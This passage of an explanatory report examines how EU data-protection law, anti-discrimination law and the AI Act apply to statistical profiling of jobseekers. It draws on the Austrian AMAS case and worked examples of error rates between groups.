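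The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations. The court found no sign that Austrian caseworkers would do so against their instructions. This was a prediction, because AMAS had run only as a pilot. The Swedish figures make the prediction plausible, but the Polish figures show that staff may rarely overrule the computer even when they can. The service's training slides also described cases in which caseworkers could not change a classification.

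The GDPR gives people extra rights to information about the logic of an automated decision. Under the judgment, AMAS was only an aid to caseworkers, so jobseekers could not have claimed those rights under Article 22. The article therefore protects jobseekers less when a service gives its caseworkers more discretion.

Eurofound reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. By then the employment service could not restart AMAS. The 2020 order had also covered data storage, so the service had deleted everything connected with the system that autumn, before its first court victory. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* quotes the head of the service, Johannes Kopf, who valued the lost work at around €2.5 million and said a new system would probably use AI instead of the old regression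 calculations.

### What a jobseeker must show to prove discrimination

The AMAS judgments concerned data protection. They did not settle whether the system discriminated, for example by lowering women's scores. EU directives from 2000 and 2006 forbid discrimination by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in access to vocational guidance and training. They distinguish two forms:

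- **Direct discrimination** means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute.
- **Indirect discrimination** means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

In both cases, the jobseeker first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The employment service must then prove that it did not discriminate.

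Suppose that AMAS gave a man a 26% chance on the long-term test and an otherwise identical woman 24%. The cut-off was 25%, so only the woman would go into group C and lose general access to courses. She could use the published weights to show that her sex made the difference, which would be strong evidence of direct discrimination. The accuracy of the prediction would be a weak defence for the service. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers go on charging women and men different prices on the basis of statistics.

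Using age is easier to defend, because the directive allows different treatment by age if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy. Governments can also give extra help to a disadvantaged group, so a model that adds points to give women more support is easier to defend legally than one that takes support away from them.

The directives on race and on employment do not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, but a separate EU regulation entitles citizens of other member states to the same help from employment offices as nationals. AMAS put these citizens in a different category from Austrians, so a German or Romanian jobseeker who was denied a course because of that category could have had a claim. The rights of people from outside the EU depend more on their residence status and on national law.

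Most models that leave out protected attributes can discriminate only indirectly. Suppose a service restricts access to courses for people with high risk scores, and previous part-time work raises the score. If 15% of women and 7% of men lose access, a woman could argue that the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage. EU law sets no fixed ratio, such as the 0.8 used in the US, at which a difference becomes unlawful.

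The service could then argue that it needs the model to distribute scarce places. That argument would be harder to make if another model worked equally well with a smaller gap, as penalised logistic regression did compared with the random forest in the German audit.

A jobseeker rarely has the figures for such a comparison. The Court of Justice has made it somewhat easier to bring a claim without them. In *Meister* (2012) it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information about the successful candidate, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), an Austrian case about part-time work, it held that a claimant need not produce specific statistics that she cannot easily obtain. General labour-market figures can be enough to start with, but they do not show how often a particular model overlooks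 women who need help.

A claim about ethnic origin may also need evidence about a specific ethnic group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and that the disadvantage must fall on people of a particular ethnic origin. Audits like the Flemish one compare everyone of foreign origin with everyone else. A gap between such broad groups matters for policy, but it may not be enough to support a claim in court.

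### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that do not depend on a jobseeker's complaint. Its third annex lists high-risk uses of AI, and three categories are relevant to employment services:

- systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them;
- systems that determine access to vocational training institutions or assign people to them;
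- systems for recruitment or selection, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

The first category is the most important for profiling. The Act's preamble mentions social services that protect people who lose their jobs, so a model that decides who may have a course or a subsidy probably falls under it. It is less clear whether the category covers a model that only decides whom a caseworker calls first. The third category could cover tools that shortlist jobseekers for vacancies. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

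The AI Act might not cover a very simple model, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some basic predictions from past averages. AMAS scored people by the success rate of similar jobseekers in the past, so its developers could have argued that it was not AI. That argument would not work for the Flemish model, which is a random forest.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. This partly helps auditors, who cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

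The employment service that uses the system must itself assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it, must monitor how it works, and must tell jobseekers that it is in use. As a public body, the service must also register the use and assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. People significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's extra rights, this right applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing, so it could help jobseekers in a system like the Austrian one.

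These duties are not yet in force. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the uses in the annex, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A service that already has a profiling model could therefore run it for several more years before the full requirements apply.

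### Errors that only group comparisons reveal

The safeguards catch different errors, and some errors escape most of them.

| Error | Caseworker | Individual legal claim | What else could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong or missing fact about one person | Often, after an interview | Yes, the GDPR gives a right to correction | Checks of the records |
| Points deducted for being a woman | Only if the weights are visible | Yes, as direct discrimination | A look at the list of predictors |
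| More missed cases in one group | Hardly ever | Possible, but difficult to prove | An audit of outcomes by group |
| A missed case whom nobody invites | No | Unlikely, as the person may not know | Follow-up of people without a flag |
| A course that does not help | Rarely | Hardly ever | A trial or an evaluation |

Human oversight works best for people who meet a caseworker. In Sweden, new jobseekers usually have a meeting within two weeks, so a caseworker can notice when someone with a good score has a serious problem. If a service uses the score to decide who gets a meeting, nobody can correct the mistake for people wrongly left out until their next contact with the service.

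Even a careful caseworker sees too few cases to detect a moderate difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a model misses 40% of the women who become long-term unemployed and 30% of the men. A caseworker who follows 30 such women and 30 such men would expect the model to miss 12 women and 9 men. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 12 percentage points, larger than the true gap of 10, so the caseworker could easily see no gap or the opposite one. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the standard error falls to about 2 points, so the gap would be clear. Only the employment service, or an auditor with access to its records, has that many cases.

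The AI Act's duty to check for bias is the safeguard best suited to such errors, but the Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion. A developer could report that scores mean the same for women and men and leave out the difference in missed cases. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require developers to report the number of missed cases and false alarms in each group, and what happens to the people the model flags.
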